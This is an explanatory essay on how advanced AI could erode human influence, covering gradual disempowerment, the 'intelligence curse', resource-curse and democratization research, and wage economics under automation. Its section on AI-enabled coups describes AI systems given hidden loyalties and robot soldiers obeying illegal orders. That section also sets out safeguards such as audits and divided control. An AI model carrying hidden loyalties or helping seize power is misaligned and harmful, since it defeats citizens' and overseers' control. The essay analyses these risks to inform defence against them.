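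Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even if governments never turned against them. A government might go on holding elections and providing services but have less reason to respond when people complained. It might also find the change hard to reverse. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that removing AI from the military would endanger a country's security, so governments would have to keep relying on automated defence.

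AI systems could also write laws and contracts too long and complicated for any human lawyer to follow. Citizens would then need an AI system just to find out what their rights were. Parliament would still pass the laws, and judges might still sign the rulings, but without understanding them.

### Why the checks might fail together

People usually use one institution to fix another. When nineteenth-century factories maimed workers, newspapers reported it and parliaments passed safety laws. A government that abuses its power may face hostile newspapers and businesses that move abroad. An optimist can therefore accept that AI would weaken people's influence over the economy and still expect voters to correct the result.

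Kulveit and colleagues doubt this because money shapes political decisions and the stories people hear, and those stories affect how people vote and what they buy. The economy, culture and the state also all depend on human participation, so AI could weaken all three at once. If three checks each had an independent 20% chance of failing, they would all fail only 0.8% of the time. If a single cause could make all three fail, the chance would be closer to 20%.

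A hypothetical democracy of ten million people shows how the loop might work. Most of its tax revenue comes from data-centre and robotics companies that human shareholders own and AI systems run from day to day. Every AI system follows its instructions. The government uses the revenue to pay each citizen a monthly income.

One cold winter the grid cannot supply both the companies and homes. The energy ministry asks its own AI system for options. Cutting off the companies for a month would cost the treasury $2 billion, or $200 per citizen, while cutting off homes for two hours each evening would cost it almost nothing. The companies' systems, which have instructions to protect profits, submit 3,000 pages of evidence in favour of the evening blackouts. The evidence is accurate. The minister reads a summary written by another AI system and chooses the blackouts.

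Over the next few weeks, news feeds fill with videos explaining that short blackouts protect the monthly payment. The companies paid for some of the videos, and recommendation systems promote the videos because people watch them to the end. An opposition party promises to put homes first but has to admit that payments might fall, and it loses the election.

The companies now know they will get electricity in a shortage, so they build more data centres. The next winter's shortage is worse, and the companies' share of tax revenue is higher. After ten such winters, the rules for sharing out electricity run to tens of thousands of pages. A government that wanted to reverse the rules would need AI systems to rewrite them, and would risk the tax revenue that pays for everything else.

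Ordinary politics could have broken this loop at several points. The government could have made the companies build their own power stations after the first winter, and voters could have decided that heating their homes in the evening was worth $200. Blackouts are also easy to notice, and visible harm tends to anger voters, so institutions' effects on one another can correct a problem as well as worsen it. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why the harmful effects might outweigh the corrective ones, but do not show that they would.

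A further difficulty is that shareholders might keep control. If the companies' AI systems still obey them, the country is an oligarchy (rule by a few). For everyone to lose control, the shareholders would have to lose it too. That might happen if companies with cautious owners kept losing to companies that let AI decide, or if owners could no longer follow what their companies were doing.

The people in this country at least keep their votes. In the *Taxonomy* scenario, robots are legal persons who take part in politics, and humans become a minority of the electorate.

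### Where the argument comes from and how strong it is

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a similar slow failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning makes measurable goals easier to achieve, while goals that people cannot measure fall behind. For example, a police force might use it to reduce reported crime without reducing crime. As more of society ran on such targets, people would gradually lose the ability to steer it. In 2021 Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, described a "production web" of automated companies that trade mainly with one another and that no human fully understands.

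Christiano's slow failure happens because AI systems pursue crude substitutes for what people want. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if each system did what its user wanted. They also explain why institutions have served people so far, which Christiano did not try to do.

The paper supports its case with argument and historical analogy. It does not measure disempowerment or estimate how likely it is. Its central claims are mostly about what "could" happen, and it accepts that AI might make people richer and improve public services along the way. It also acknowledges that nobody, including its authors, has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing disempowerment.

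Some supporters are more certain. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, treats gradual disempowerment as the default outcome even if developers solve AI alignment, and doubts that humanity would survive it for long. The paper gives reasons to take that possibility seriously, but not enough to call it the default. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes several such scenarios for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption.

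### Attempts to define and measure the loss

According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal framework that clearly defines it, even within the narrow field of military AI. Kulveit and colleagues point to the same gap in their research agenda. They ask how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, where the tipping points lie, and how to judge whether a remedy works.

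*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) uses the simplest definition of human economic power, which is the share of all labour income that goes to people, counting the work of AI systems as labour. It assumes that wages fall exponentially as AI does more of the work, according to w = w₀e^(−λL), where w₀ is the starting wage, L is the share of work that AI does and λ sets how fast wages fall. Human power is zero by definition when AI does all the work, because people who do no work receive no labour income. The measure leaves out votes and property, the two things optimists rely on most.

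Sienicki and Sienicki use a scale for human agency that runs from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). They describe the scale as conceptual shorthand and acknowledge that neither it nor their definition of disempowerment specifies how influence is distributed among people.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) makes a more careful attempt, starting with a single person who relies on an AI system for advice. It requires that a measure of control distinguish steering from luck. One well-known measure, which the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced in 2021, averages how well someone could do across many possible goals. It fails this test because a person who receives a fortune whatever she does scores highly without steering anything. The Qatari pensioner is a smaller example of the same problem. One way of ranking situations avoids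 this problem, but it leaves many pairs uncompared, so it cannot produce a single number.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulates the feedback between the economy, politics and culture. In the model, governments concentrate on visible crises and treat human deliberation as a harmful delay, so people lose the expertise they would need to challenge AI decisions. The simulated society passes a point of no return within 15 to 20 years without safeguards, or 25 to 35 years if it has procedures for challenging decisions and guarantees a minimum of attention for serious problems. These numbers are not forecasts because they depend on assumed parameters, and the simulation shows only that this feedback loop is possible if the assumptions hold.

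*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest measurement so far, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. The lead authors work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and two other authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements or lead them to act against their own values. In some, users asked exactly what to write to a romantic partner and when to send it, and appeared to send the messages unchanged.

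Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, though rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Moderate and severe cases together seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. That trend comes from conversations that users chose to send feedback on, so it may partly reflect a change in who sent feedback.

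Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Companies that train AI on what users approve of may unintentionally encourage people to hand over their judgement. This fits the claim that people could give up influence willingly, although Sharma and colleagues note that some users may want to defer to someone else.

The study links these findings to gradual disempowerment through an intermediate stage, in which people working with AI compete with people working alone before AI systems compete with people directly. If the teams with AI win because they are faster, but what they produce reflects their human members' values less and less, important work will drift away from what people want while people still appear to be doing it. The study does not test whether this is happening.

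The study also measures something narrower than control. By its definition, a prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his own values is not disempowered, even though he has little influence over how the state treats him. People could therefore lose most of their influence over the economy and the state without any change in the study's figures.

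## Whether governments would still serve people whose work they do not need

In *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe a danger in which some people stay in charge, at least for a while, but lose their reasons to look after everyone else. This differs from gradual disempowerment, which could end with nobody in charge. The officials and owners who command the AI systems could still choose to pay for schools and pensions, but Drago and Laine expect most of them not to.

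### Why spending on people would stop paying off

Drago and Laine think that powerful actors (states, companies and other large organisations) look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money as taxpayers, workers and customers. They can also affect whether a ruler stays in power, by voting or threatening to revolt.

The first reason is that public spending on people can bring in more tax than it costs. Suppose a government spends $200,000 on a girl's education and later collects $600,000 in taxes on her earnings. The government profits from her schooling and, less directly, from the roads she drives on and the courts that enforce her contracts. If machines do all the work, she will have no earnings to tax, and the government will get nothing back. Employers are in a similar position. Silicon Valley companies offered programmers free meals and laundry because programmers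 were scarce, and a company that needs no programmers has no reason to offer them these benefits.

Governments would still collect taxes, but from AI companies and the firms that use their systems. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. Drago and Laine suggest that the intelligence curse will be taking hold when rich countries' finances start to look more like Saudi Arabia's, with AI in place of oil.

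A common objection is that people will always want humans in some jobs; most parents, for example, would rather have a human teacher than a machine. Drago and Laine reply that someone must still pay the teacher. A government that doesn't need educated workers has no financial reason to fund schools, and parents without wages can't pay fees. A country could tax AI companies to give everyone a basic income, but Drago and Laine fear that it would then fall behind countries that let the companies reinvest the money.

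Drago and Laine conclude that states would have an incentive to slash public spending, and that most people would at best live on charity. This conclusion is too strong because it considers only the loss of the financial reason to spend on people. If citizens could still vote a government out, it would have a reason to pay for their schools and pensions even if it never got the money back. Drago and Laine partly accept this, writing that "democracy is likely a necessary precondition" for breaking the intelligence curse. Their argument therefore depends on whether people would keep their political power after losing their economic power.

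### What research on oil and democracy has found

Some governments already fund themselves mainly from rents such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states. Many researchers believe that such revenue helps autocrats stay in power, which is one part of what they call the resource curse.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) was an early statistical test of whether reliance on oil makes countries less democratic, using data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Ross scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and measured its reliance on oil as the value of its fuel exports divided by its GDP. He adjusted for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership, and the democracy score five years earlier. Each additional percentage point in the ratio of fuel exports to GDP was associated with a democracy score about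 0.035 points lower five years later. In countries such as Angola and Kuwait, where fuel exports were worth about 45% of GDP, that adds up to roughly 1.5 points.

Oil did less harm in richer countries. In Ross's model, a discovery that raised oil exports by $10 billion a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income per person was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. Exports of food and other crops did not do this harm. Farming employs far more people than oil drilling, so this fits the idea that the harm comes from revenue that takes few workers to produce.

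Ross tested three explanations. Oil-rich governments might tax people lightly and spend freely, so that fewer people demand a say. They might spend more on armed forces to put down unrest. Or oil-based growth might not move people into the industrial and service jobs where they learn to organise and think for themselves. He found some support for each, but none explained much. Allowing for taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%, and allowing for military spending by 6%.

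The explanation about jobs is the most relevant to automation. Countries where more people worked in industry tended to be more democratic, while school enrolment, life expectancy and city living made no clear difference. That supports the pessimists' belief that work gives people political power. However, Ross had job figures for only about 75 countries, and among those countries oil had no clear effect on democracy.

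He also reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with its own past. Oil states may differ from other countries in ways unrelated to oil, such as having a powerful royal family, and those differences might keep them undemocratic.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo pursued this objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), following countries over time with data going back to 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on natural resources, and many of their tests suggested a "resource blessing".

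Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with substantial oil production became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, countries without it became democracies more than twice as often. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries that produced at least $500 of oil per person each year, the difference was fivefold.

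Andersen and Ross attribute the change to who received the money. Until the 1970s, a handful of international companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised their oil industries or forced the companies to accept worse terms, which gave rulers large incomes of their own. Theories of the rentier state are about rulers with such incomes, so Andersen and Ross think the effect was hidden by adding 175 years of data from when few rulers had them.

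Ross and Andersen's reply is fairly convincing. Ross was defending his own earlier finding, but they used their critics' data, and the result held when they compared countries with their own past. The reply still relies on evidence from a few decades in which many countries without much oil became democratic for reasons unrelated to oil, such as the end of Soviet control over Eastern Europe.

These studies support a narrower claim than the intelligence curse. They suggest that oil money helps existing dictators stay in power, not that it turns established democracies into dictatorships. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries that were already highly democratic did not.

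### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway is the most encouraging case. It has saved its oil money in a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and it ranks second in the world on the Human Development Index, which combines income, health and education. Norwegians elect the governments that manage the fund. When Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had an honest civil service and a critical press. Steinar Holden, an economist who has advised the country's finance ministry, says it is hard to know how far countries without those advantages could copy Norway.

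Drago and Laine compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, an example they take from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each for decades. Between 1995 and 2014, both earned slightly over $8,000 per person from natural resources. In Oman, Sultan Qaboos spent heavily on public services, and child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, President Teodoro Obiang's circle kept the money. Most people stayed extremely poor, and infant mortality fell only from 263 deaths per 1,000 births to 109.

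Neither Omanis nor Equatorial Guineans could vote out their ruler, so elections cannot explain why Omanis lived so much better. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as most Gulf monarchies did, especially Oman. If they are right, Omanis got their hospitals partly through a crude form of control. They had no say in how Qaboos governed, but they could make it dangerous for him to neglect them.

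Qatar's pensions are only limited evidence that a ruler will look after people whose work he does not need. Drago and Laine argue that if Gulf rulers share their wealth partly because they fear unrest, they might share less once AI systems could detect almost any plot and armed drones could stop an uprising. They add that a regime that has bought off its people can go back to repressing them.

Norway is also a limited precedent. It gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, so the government still depends mainly on an economy that needs Norwegian workers. No country has yet had a government that did not need its people at all, and Norway shows only that voters can stay in charge of an enormous windfall while the state needs them for other things.

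### How AI revenue would differ from oil revenue

In some ways AI would make governments even less dependent on their citizens than oil has. Oil fields run dry, which gives oil states a reason to develop other industries and the workers for them. Saudi Arabia has a plan to do this and has tried to reform its treatment of women at the same time. AI would not run out, so it would not give governments the same reason to invest in workers. Oil-rich rulers also still need human soldiers, police officers and clerks, a need that full automation would remove.

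Other differences are more hopeful. Most of the leading AI companies are American, and the United States was a rich democracy long before it had an AI industry. Ross estimates that oil does little harm in countries that rich. (China, the other leading country in AI, already lacks competitive national elections.) AI may also be less profitable than oil. If many companies sold similar systems, competition would push prices down, and most of the gains would go to customers instead of a few sellers and the governments that taxed them.

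The source of the money also matters. Oil revenue comes largely from foreign buyers, and in most oil states it goes straight to the government. By contrast, a government would probably have to tax AI profits, as it taxes the profits of other companies. In Ross's data, countries that raise more of their revenue from taxes on goods, incomes and profits tend to be more democratic. The usual explanation is that people who pay taxes demand a say in return, so if five AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, those companies would be the ones in a position to demand a say.

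### Why rulers gave people the vote

For most of history, few people had any say in choosing their rulers. The reasons this changed may help predict whether the change will last. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews the research and concludes that democracy spread mainly because ruling groups found it in their interest to share power. Researchers disagree about which interests mattered most, and their theories have different implications for a world without work.

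The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson emphasise the threat of revolution as a cause of democracy. A ruler who fears an uprising can promise cheap bread, but he can break that promise once the unrest has passed. Giving people the vote is more convincing, because they can use it again in later years. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's electoral reform of 1832, is supposed to have said that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". If machines could put down any uprising, rulers would no longer have this reason to share power. Von Knebel doubts that fear of the population was the main cause of democracy, partly because countries with many guns in private hands are not noticeably more democratic.

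A second theory, which goes back to the sociologist Charles Tilly among others, is that governments granted political rights because they needed taxes and soldiers to fight wars. In early modern England and France, rulers wanted more taxes, and taxpayers demanded representation in return. Later governments needed mass armies, and found it easier to recruit men who had political rights. Von Knebel notes that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around the time of major wars. A government with robot soldiers and revenue from AI companies would not have to make either bargain with its citizens.

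However, the bargain has never been automatic. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that harsh taxes in the Middle East provoked revolts but not demands for democracy.

Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico, also economists, explain Britain's reforms without relying on threats. When few men could vote, a politician could win by doing favours for small groups of them. As the electorate grew, favours for everyone became too expensive, so politicians had to offer services everyone could use, such as clean water and sewers. Many rich voters preferred that kind of government, particularly in crowded cities where disease spread easily.

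Their theory is the most hopeful of the three for a world without work. Rich people would still want clean air, honest courts and protection from epidemics, even if no one else had a job. They would gain less from democracy if they could buy all of these privately, or if AI systems could run public services well without pressure from voters.

Employers had another reason to accept democracy and the public schools that came with it, since they needed educated workers. Full automation would remove that reason.

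In 2021 the researcher Ben Garfinkel concluded that automation would weaken democracy. Trammell and Patel summarise the reasoning: industry gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organise, and they will lose their political power once AI takes their economic power away. Von Knebel similarly considers large-scale automation of work and rising inequality the greatest threats AI poses to democracy.

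Inequality affects how much the rich fear voters. The political scientist Carles Boix argues that elites accept democracy more easily when the gap between rich and poor is small, because poor voters then demand less redistribution. Full automation would probably widen that gap. But Boix also argues that the rich fear voters less if they can move their capital abroad, and Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make capital even more mobile. The rich might then put up with elections because voters could take little from them, which would leave people with votes that gave them little power.

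### Whether voters could keep their power

These theories explain how people gained the vote better than how they would lose it. An institution can outlast its original causes. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, for example, but the men it no longer needed to conscript kept the vote. By then, parties and courts depended on elections, as did thousands of officials for their careers. Anyone trying to end elections would have had to overcome all these groups.

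However, the government still needed those men's taxes and work, so the end of the draft tested only one part of the pessimists' theory. Democracies can also fail while governments still need people. Von Knebel cites research that found 42 countries becoming more autocratic in 2023, and that only about one in five democracies avoids a breakdown once this process begins. Established institutions may delay the loss of control, but these figures give little reason to expect them to prevent it permanently.

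Drago and Laine also concede that culture and institutions have a lot of inertia. In a later essay in *The Intelligence Curse*, they argue that incentives outweigh this inertia in the long run, because states compete and have to adopt whatever makes them strong. In their example, bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could have bronze weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm large numbers of foot soldiers, and power and wealth then became more evenly spread. Since industrialisation, the strongest countries have generally been those with educated and fairly free populations, but new technology could change that.

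Drago and Laine's argument is weaker if the economy has grown enormously. Scott Alexander calculates that in an economy 100 times as large, keeping everyone comfortable would take only 1% of national income. A country that spent this much would hardly fall behind one that did not. Drago and Laine reply that greed and rivalry between states have no natural limit. That is true, but a rival would gain so little by cutting the last 1% that competition alone seems unlikely to force the cut. Competition is a stronger reason to expect that governments, like firms, will remove people from decisions because they are too slow.

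Pensioners are the optimists' best present-day evidence. They do no paid work, but politicians who threaten their pensions or health care risk losing their votes. Drago and Laine's theory is consistent with this, because pensioners still affect who holds power.

Today's pensioners have allies who work. Most workers have parents they might otherwise have to support, and expect to retire themselves, so they have reasons to defend pensions too. Many pensioners also paid into the system for decades, which gives them a claim that someone who has never worked could not make. Under full automation, no group of voters could withhold work on behalf of the others. The success of pensioners is therefore good evidence that people can use votes to protect income they do not earn, as long as the government has to respect election results. It may have to partly because workers can withhold their labor.

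Trammell and Patel think that people could keep real power without working. They argue that power can come from the ability to cause serious disruption as well as from being needed for production, and that AI may spread this ability even as it makes workers unnecessary. Their extreme example is a disgruntled worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him $100,000 a year. They do not want anyone to have that much power, but they hope for a system in which people have enough to insist on a say in laws and in how resources are shared, and too little to cause worldwide collapse. They compare this to exercise. When people stopped doing physical jobs, many became unfit, and the remedy was to go to the gym.

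Trammell and Patel are right that workers have no monopoly on power. But they do not describe a form of disruption strong enough to restrain a government and safe enough to give to millions of people. Governments would also have good reasons to suppress anything like the virus threat, and most citizens would support them. A minority of blackmailers could harm everyone without giving the majority a say. And if a few people controlled the best surveillance and weapons, as the charioteers controlled bronze, disruption would be hardest when people most needed it. Trammell and Patel themselves note that a robotic army could make revolutions much easier to suppress, and warn against assuming that democracy will survive by default.

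### How a small group could seize a state

People might also lose their votes suddenly. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let one person or a very small group take over a state, even an established democracy.

They argue that the power of soldiers and officials to refuse orders restrains even dictators. If AI systems do these jobs, a president who orders an illegal attack on parliament needs only the systems to obey. Once in power, the new ruler could replace even the allies who helped with the coup, and would then need no one's cooperation.

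The three researchers describe several ways this could become possible. The first requires no secrecy. In one of their scenarios, a country facing a dangerous rival rushes to replace soldiers with robots, and nobody has to be planning a coup when the army buys them. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first when the two conflict. Some of the robots then follow illegal orders.

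Developers could also give AI systems a hidden loyalty. A company's chief executive might, for example, have its AI systems build the same loyalty into every later generation, until the army is using some of them. Alternatively, a few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan strategy, spread propaganda or gain control of military systems. They might not need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

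All of this requires AI well beyond what existed when the three researchers wrote, including robots able to replace human soldiers. Armies and governments would also have to trust AI systems with important jobs, which they might be slow to do. The researchers expect careful testing before any military use, though they fear that competition between countries would cut it short. They give no probability for a coup, but consider the risk of extreme harm significant unless governments and companies act.

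A coup of this kind could follow from the ambition of a single leader, even if every other official still wanted to serve the public, whereas Drago and Laine's intelligence curse depends on what most governments and companies would tend to do over many years. A coup could also happen before full automation, since the leader would need to replace only enough soldiers and officials to do without those who refused.

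Davidson and colleagues recommend safeguards that do some of the work that reluctant soldiers and officials do now:

- **Rules for the systems.** Developers should train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help with coups or with planting hidden loyalties. Independent groups should test whether it does.
- **Checks on the companies.** Outside auditors should look for hidden loyalties in the models, their training data and the code that trained them. Security measures should bind senior executives as well as junior staff.
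- **Divided control.** Several independent organisations should have access to the most capable systems. Armies should buy AI from more than one supplier, and no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup.
- **Public oversight.** Legislatures as well as ministries should have technical staff who can examine what AI companies and government agencies are doing. Governments should avoid merging AI development into one central project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

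Dividing control comes closest to the shared power Trammell and Patel hope for. If two branches of government each commanded part of an automated army, either could resist an illegal order from the other, as human officers can today. This division would protect ordinary citizens only if at least one branch still answered to them. Sharing powerful AI more widely would also give more people the chance to misuse it.

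The three researchers acknowledge that a leader who already had enough support could remove many of these safeguards, but some would be harder to remove than others. A president cannot quickly rewrite limits that engineers have built into thousands of machines from different suppliers. A president who sees no easy opportunity for a coup may also never attempt one. The researchers want the safeguards in place before AI systems can give meaningful help with a coup, when soldiers and officials can still refuse to take part.

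## Whether past technological progress is a reliable guide

The arguments about oil states and robot armies assume that machines will eventually do nearly all the work people do now. People have feared this before. In the early nineteenth century, the British economist David Ricardo at first welcomed factory machines but later warned that they would leave workers without jobs. Machines took over most of the jobs he knew, but people found other work, and their wages eventually rose.

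Many optimists expect AI to follow the pattern of past technological progress. If they are right, people will keep their wages, workers will still be able to strike, and governments will still need them as taxpayers, so much of the pessimists' case will no longer apply.

### The record of the last two centuries

Over two centuries of automation, average wages rose, living standards improved, and high unemployment never became a lasting problem. Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote *Life after work*, describes this record in his article for Epoch AI but doubts that it will continue. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, told Patel in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* that a larger share of prime-age Americans had jobs in 2026 than in any earlier year except 2000.

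According to Imas, Ricardo overlooked how people would spend the money that machines saved them. When cloth and food became cheaper, households had more to spend on services such as medical care and restaurant meals, which also needed workers. The lump-of-labour fallacy is economists' name for the belief that there is only a fixed amount of work to do.

Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, measured how much of today's work is new. The US Census Bureau keeps a list of about 30,000 job titles, which it uses to classify the jobs people report. Autor and colleagues compared the editions of this list from 1930 to 2018 to find new titles, such as "mental-health counselor" (added in 1970) and "solar photovoltaic electrician" (added in 2018). They excluded titles that merely reworded old ones. They estimate that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles added since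 1940. The figure was 74% for professionals and 46% for production workers.

The 60% is approximate. The Bureau does not record how many people hold each title, so Autor and colleagues assumed that if half the titles in an occupation were new, half its workers held new ones. Some of the new titles also described older work. For example, restaurants employed sommeliers long before 2010, when the Bureau first thought them common enough to list.

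Autor and colleagues then used patents to find out which inventions had created the new work. Inventions that improved what an occupation produces, such as more efficient solar panels, led to new job titles and more employment. Inventions that automated workers' tasks, such as automatic mail sorters, reduced employment and did not lead to new titles. The job losses from automation seem to have grown since 1980, while the gains from the first kind of invention have not, though Autor and colleagues caution that their measures are too rough to confirm this.

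So automation has not reliably created jobs by itself. New jobs came from other inventions and from growing demand, and they went to people because no machine could yet do them. Under full automation, AI might still help to invent new occupations, but AI systems could fill all of them.

### When wages lagged behind

Workers have sometimes waited decades to benefit from new machines. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) reports that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average wage after inflation rose by only 12%. Allen named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and the average wage after inflation by 123%.

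Allen thinks the pause happened because Britain had too little capital. The new inventions made mills and machinery very profitable, and profits rose from about 20% of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40% by the mid-nineteenth. Most savings came from property owners, so they had to grow richer before the country could build everything the inventions required. Once the supply of capital had caught up, wages rose along with productivity.

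Nicholas Crafts, another economic historian, disputes this account in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020). Using newer data, he estimates that output per worker grew by about 38% between 1780 and 1840. He also finds that labour's share of income rose slightly in the first half of the nineteenth century, and that profits grew at the expense of landowners' rents. Wages kept up with productivity when measured against the prices of what Britain produced, but lagged behind when measured against the prices of what workers bought, because factory goods became cheaper faster than the cost of living fell. Crafts concludes that economists who want an example of technology drastically cutting labour's share "must look elsewhere".

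Crafts's correction weakens the comparison with AI, but by his own figures, British workers' real wages still rose by less than 12% in the fifty years to 1820. He blames slow technical progress and a fast-growing population. If he is right, faster progress might have raised wages sooner.

The pause may not have been unique. *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (Allen, 2021), a later study of Britain and the United States, found that average real wages were also flat after about 1970, although output per worker kept growing. On Allen's account, wages have been flat for nearly half of the time since 1770.

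Even when average wages rise, the people whose jobs disappear may not share in the gains. American telephone companies replaced most of their operators with automatic exchanges between 1920 and 1940. Imas says the operators found other work, but that it paid less and often gave them fewer hours than they wanted.

### What happened to horses

For much of the nineteenth century, machines made horses more useful. Railways carried goods between towns, and horses hauled them to and from the stations. Then lorries and tractors took over the pulling, which was nearly all that employers wanted horses for. Once an engine could do a horse's work for less than it cost to feed and keep the horse, few owners had a reason to keep one. Within about fifty years, most working horses in rich countries were gone.

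By 1870, demand for horses had grown for decades alongside new machinery. That trend was a poor guide to later demand because it lasted only as long as the machines needed horses to finish the job.

Unlike horses, people can learn new tasks when a machine takes over the old ones. This has protected workers so far, but it would not help if machines could learn the new tasks as well. People can also own property and vote, so they might live well even if nobody wanted to hire them. What happened to horses therefore suggests that people's wages and bargaining power could fall, but it doesn't tell us how people would live.

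### Why machines usually raised wages

Suppose a haulage firm has ten drivers and five lorries. A sixth lorry would be very useful. Once the firm has ten lorries, an eleventh would stand idle, and the firm would pay more to get another driver. As lorries become plentiful, each one earns the firm less and drivers become more valuable.

Economists call capital and labour gross complements if adding capital lowers capital's share of income, as in this example, and gross substitutes if adding capital raises it. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can replace one with the other. Capital and labour are gross complements if the elasticity is below 1 and gross substitutes if it is above 1.

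The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that they had been substitutes for centuries. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong, for several reasons:

- Capital's share of income in developed countries has stayed between 20% and 40%, although the amount of capital has grown enormously.
- Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares.
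- Inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which makes sense if a shortage of labour is what limits production.
- Growth in the richest countries has been fairly steady. If machines could multiply without more workers, each advance in technology could have made growth permanently faster.

Trammell and Patel also cite *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020), which reviews 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. The estimates vary widely, mainly because researchers make different assumptions about how technology changes. Trammell and Patel nevertheless take the review as strong evidence that American firms cannot easily replace labour with capital.

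*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, a larger review by Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, supports them. It collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, with an average elasticity of 0.9. Correcting for weaknesses in the studies' methods and for journals' preference for certain results lowered the average to 0.3, and both numbers are below 1. But all of these estimates come from economies in which machines needed people to build, run and repair them, so we cannot infer from them what the elasticity would be if machines no longer did.

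A standard formula shows why the elasticity matters so much:

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Y is output, K is the amount of capital and L is the number of workers. The elasticity is 1/(1 − r). If a is 0.4 and K and L both start at 1, output is also 1, and 40% of it goes to capital. Suppose capital then grows 100-fold while the number of workers stays the same.

With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1, and output becomes 1/(0.4/100 + 0.6), or about 1.7. With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5, and output becomes (0.4 × 10 + 0.6)², or about 21. If firms compete for workers and pay each one what an extra worker would add to output, the results are as follows:

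| After capital grows 100-fold | Elasticity 0.5 (complements) | Elasticity 2 (substitutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1.7 times as large | 21 times as large |
| Capital's share of income | Under 1% | 87% |
| Wage per worker | 2.7 times as high | 4.6 times as high |
| Output lost if every worker stopped | All of it | 24% |

Wages rise whether or not capital and labour are substitutes. They rise more when the two are substitutes, even though labour's share of income collapses. Pessimists who expect wages to fall therefore need a further argument.

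The last row matters more for control. With an elasticity of 2, a strike by every worker would cut output by 84% at the start, but by only 24% after capital has grown. Workers are by then paid nearly five times as much, but they have lost most of their power to halt the economy.

### What full automation would change

Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make capital a substitute for labour. Ten more lorries are of little use without drivers, but self-driving lorries would not need them, and robots could do the loading and repairs. Capital would then stay useful as it accumulated, and its share of income would rise towards 100%.

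The economist Brian Albrecht accepts the first part of this but not the second. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) argues that capital's share could rise to 60% or 70% and stay there. For labour's share to fall to almost nothing, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people, or capital must grow without limit. People stop adding capital when the return is too low to make saving worthwhile, and he puts the return they need at perhaps 3% to 5% a year. Rapid progress in AI could slow the growth of capital, because investors lose money when new chips make last year's obsolete.

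This is a good objection to the claim that easier substitution is enough to make workers irrelevant. If workers still received 30% of income, employers and governments would have strong reasons to keep them cooperative. But Albrecht says little about perfect substitution, which is roughly what full automation means.

Even if machines could perfectly substitute for human workers, that alone would not lower wages. If production needed only human and machine workers, twice as many workers would produce twice as much, and wages would stay the same. Wages fall if production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land, because each worker then has less of it to work with.

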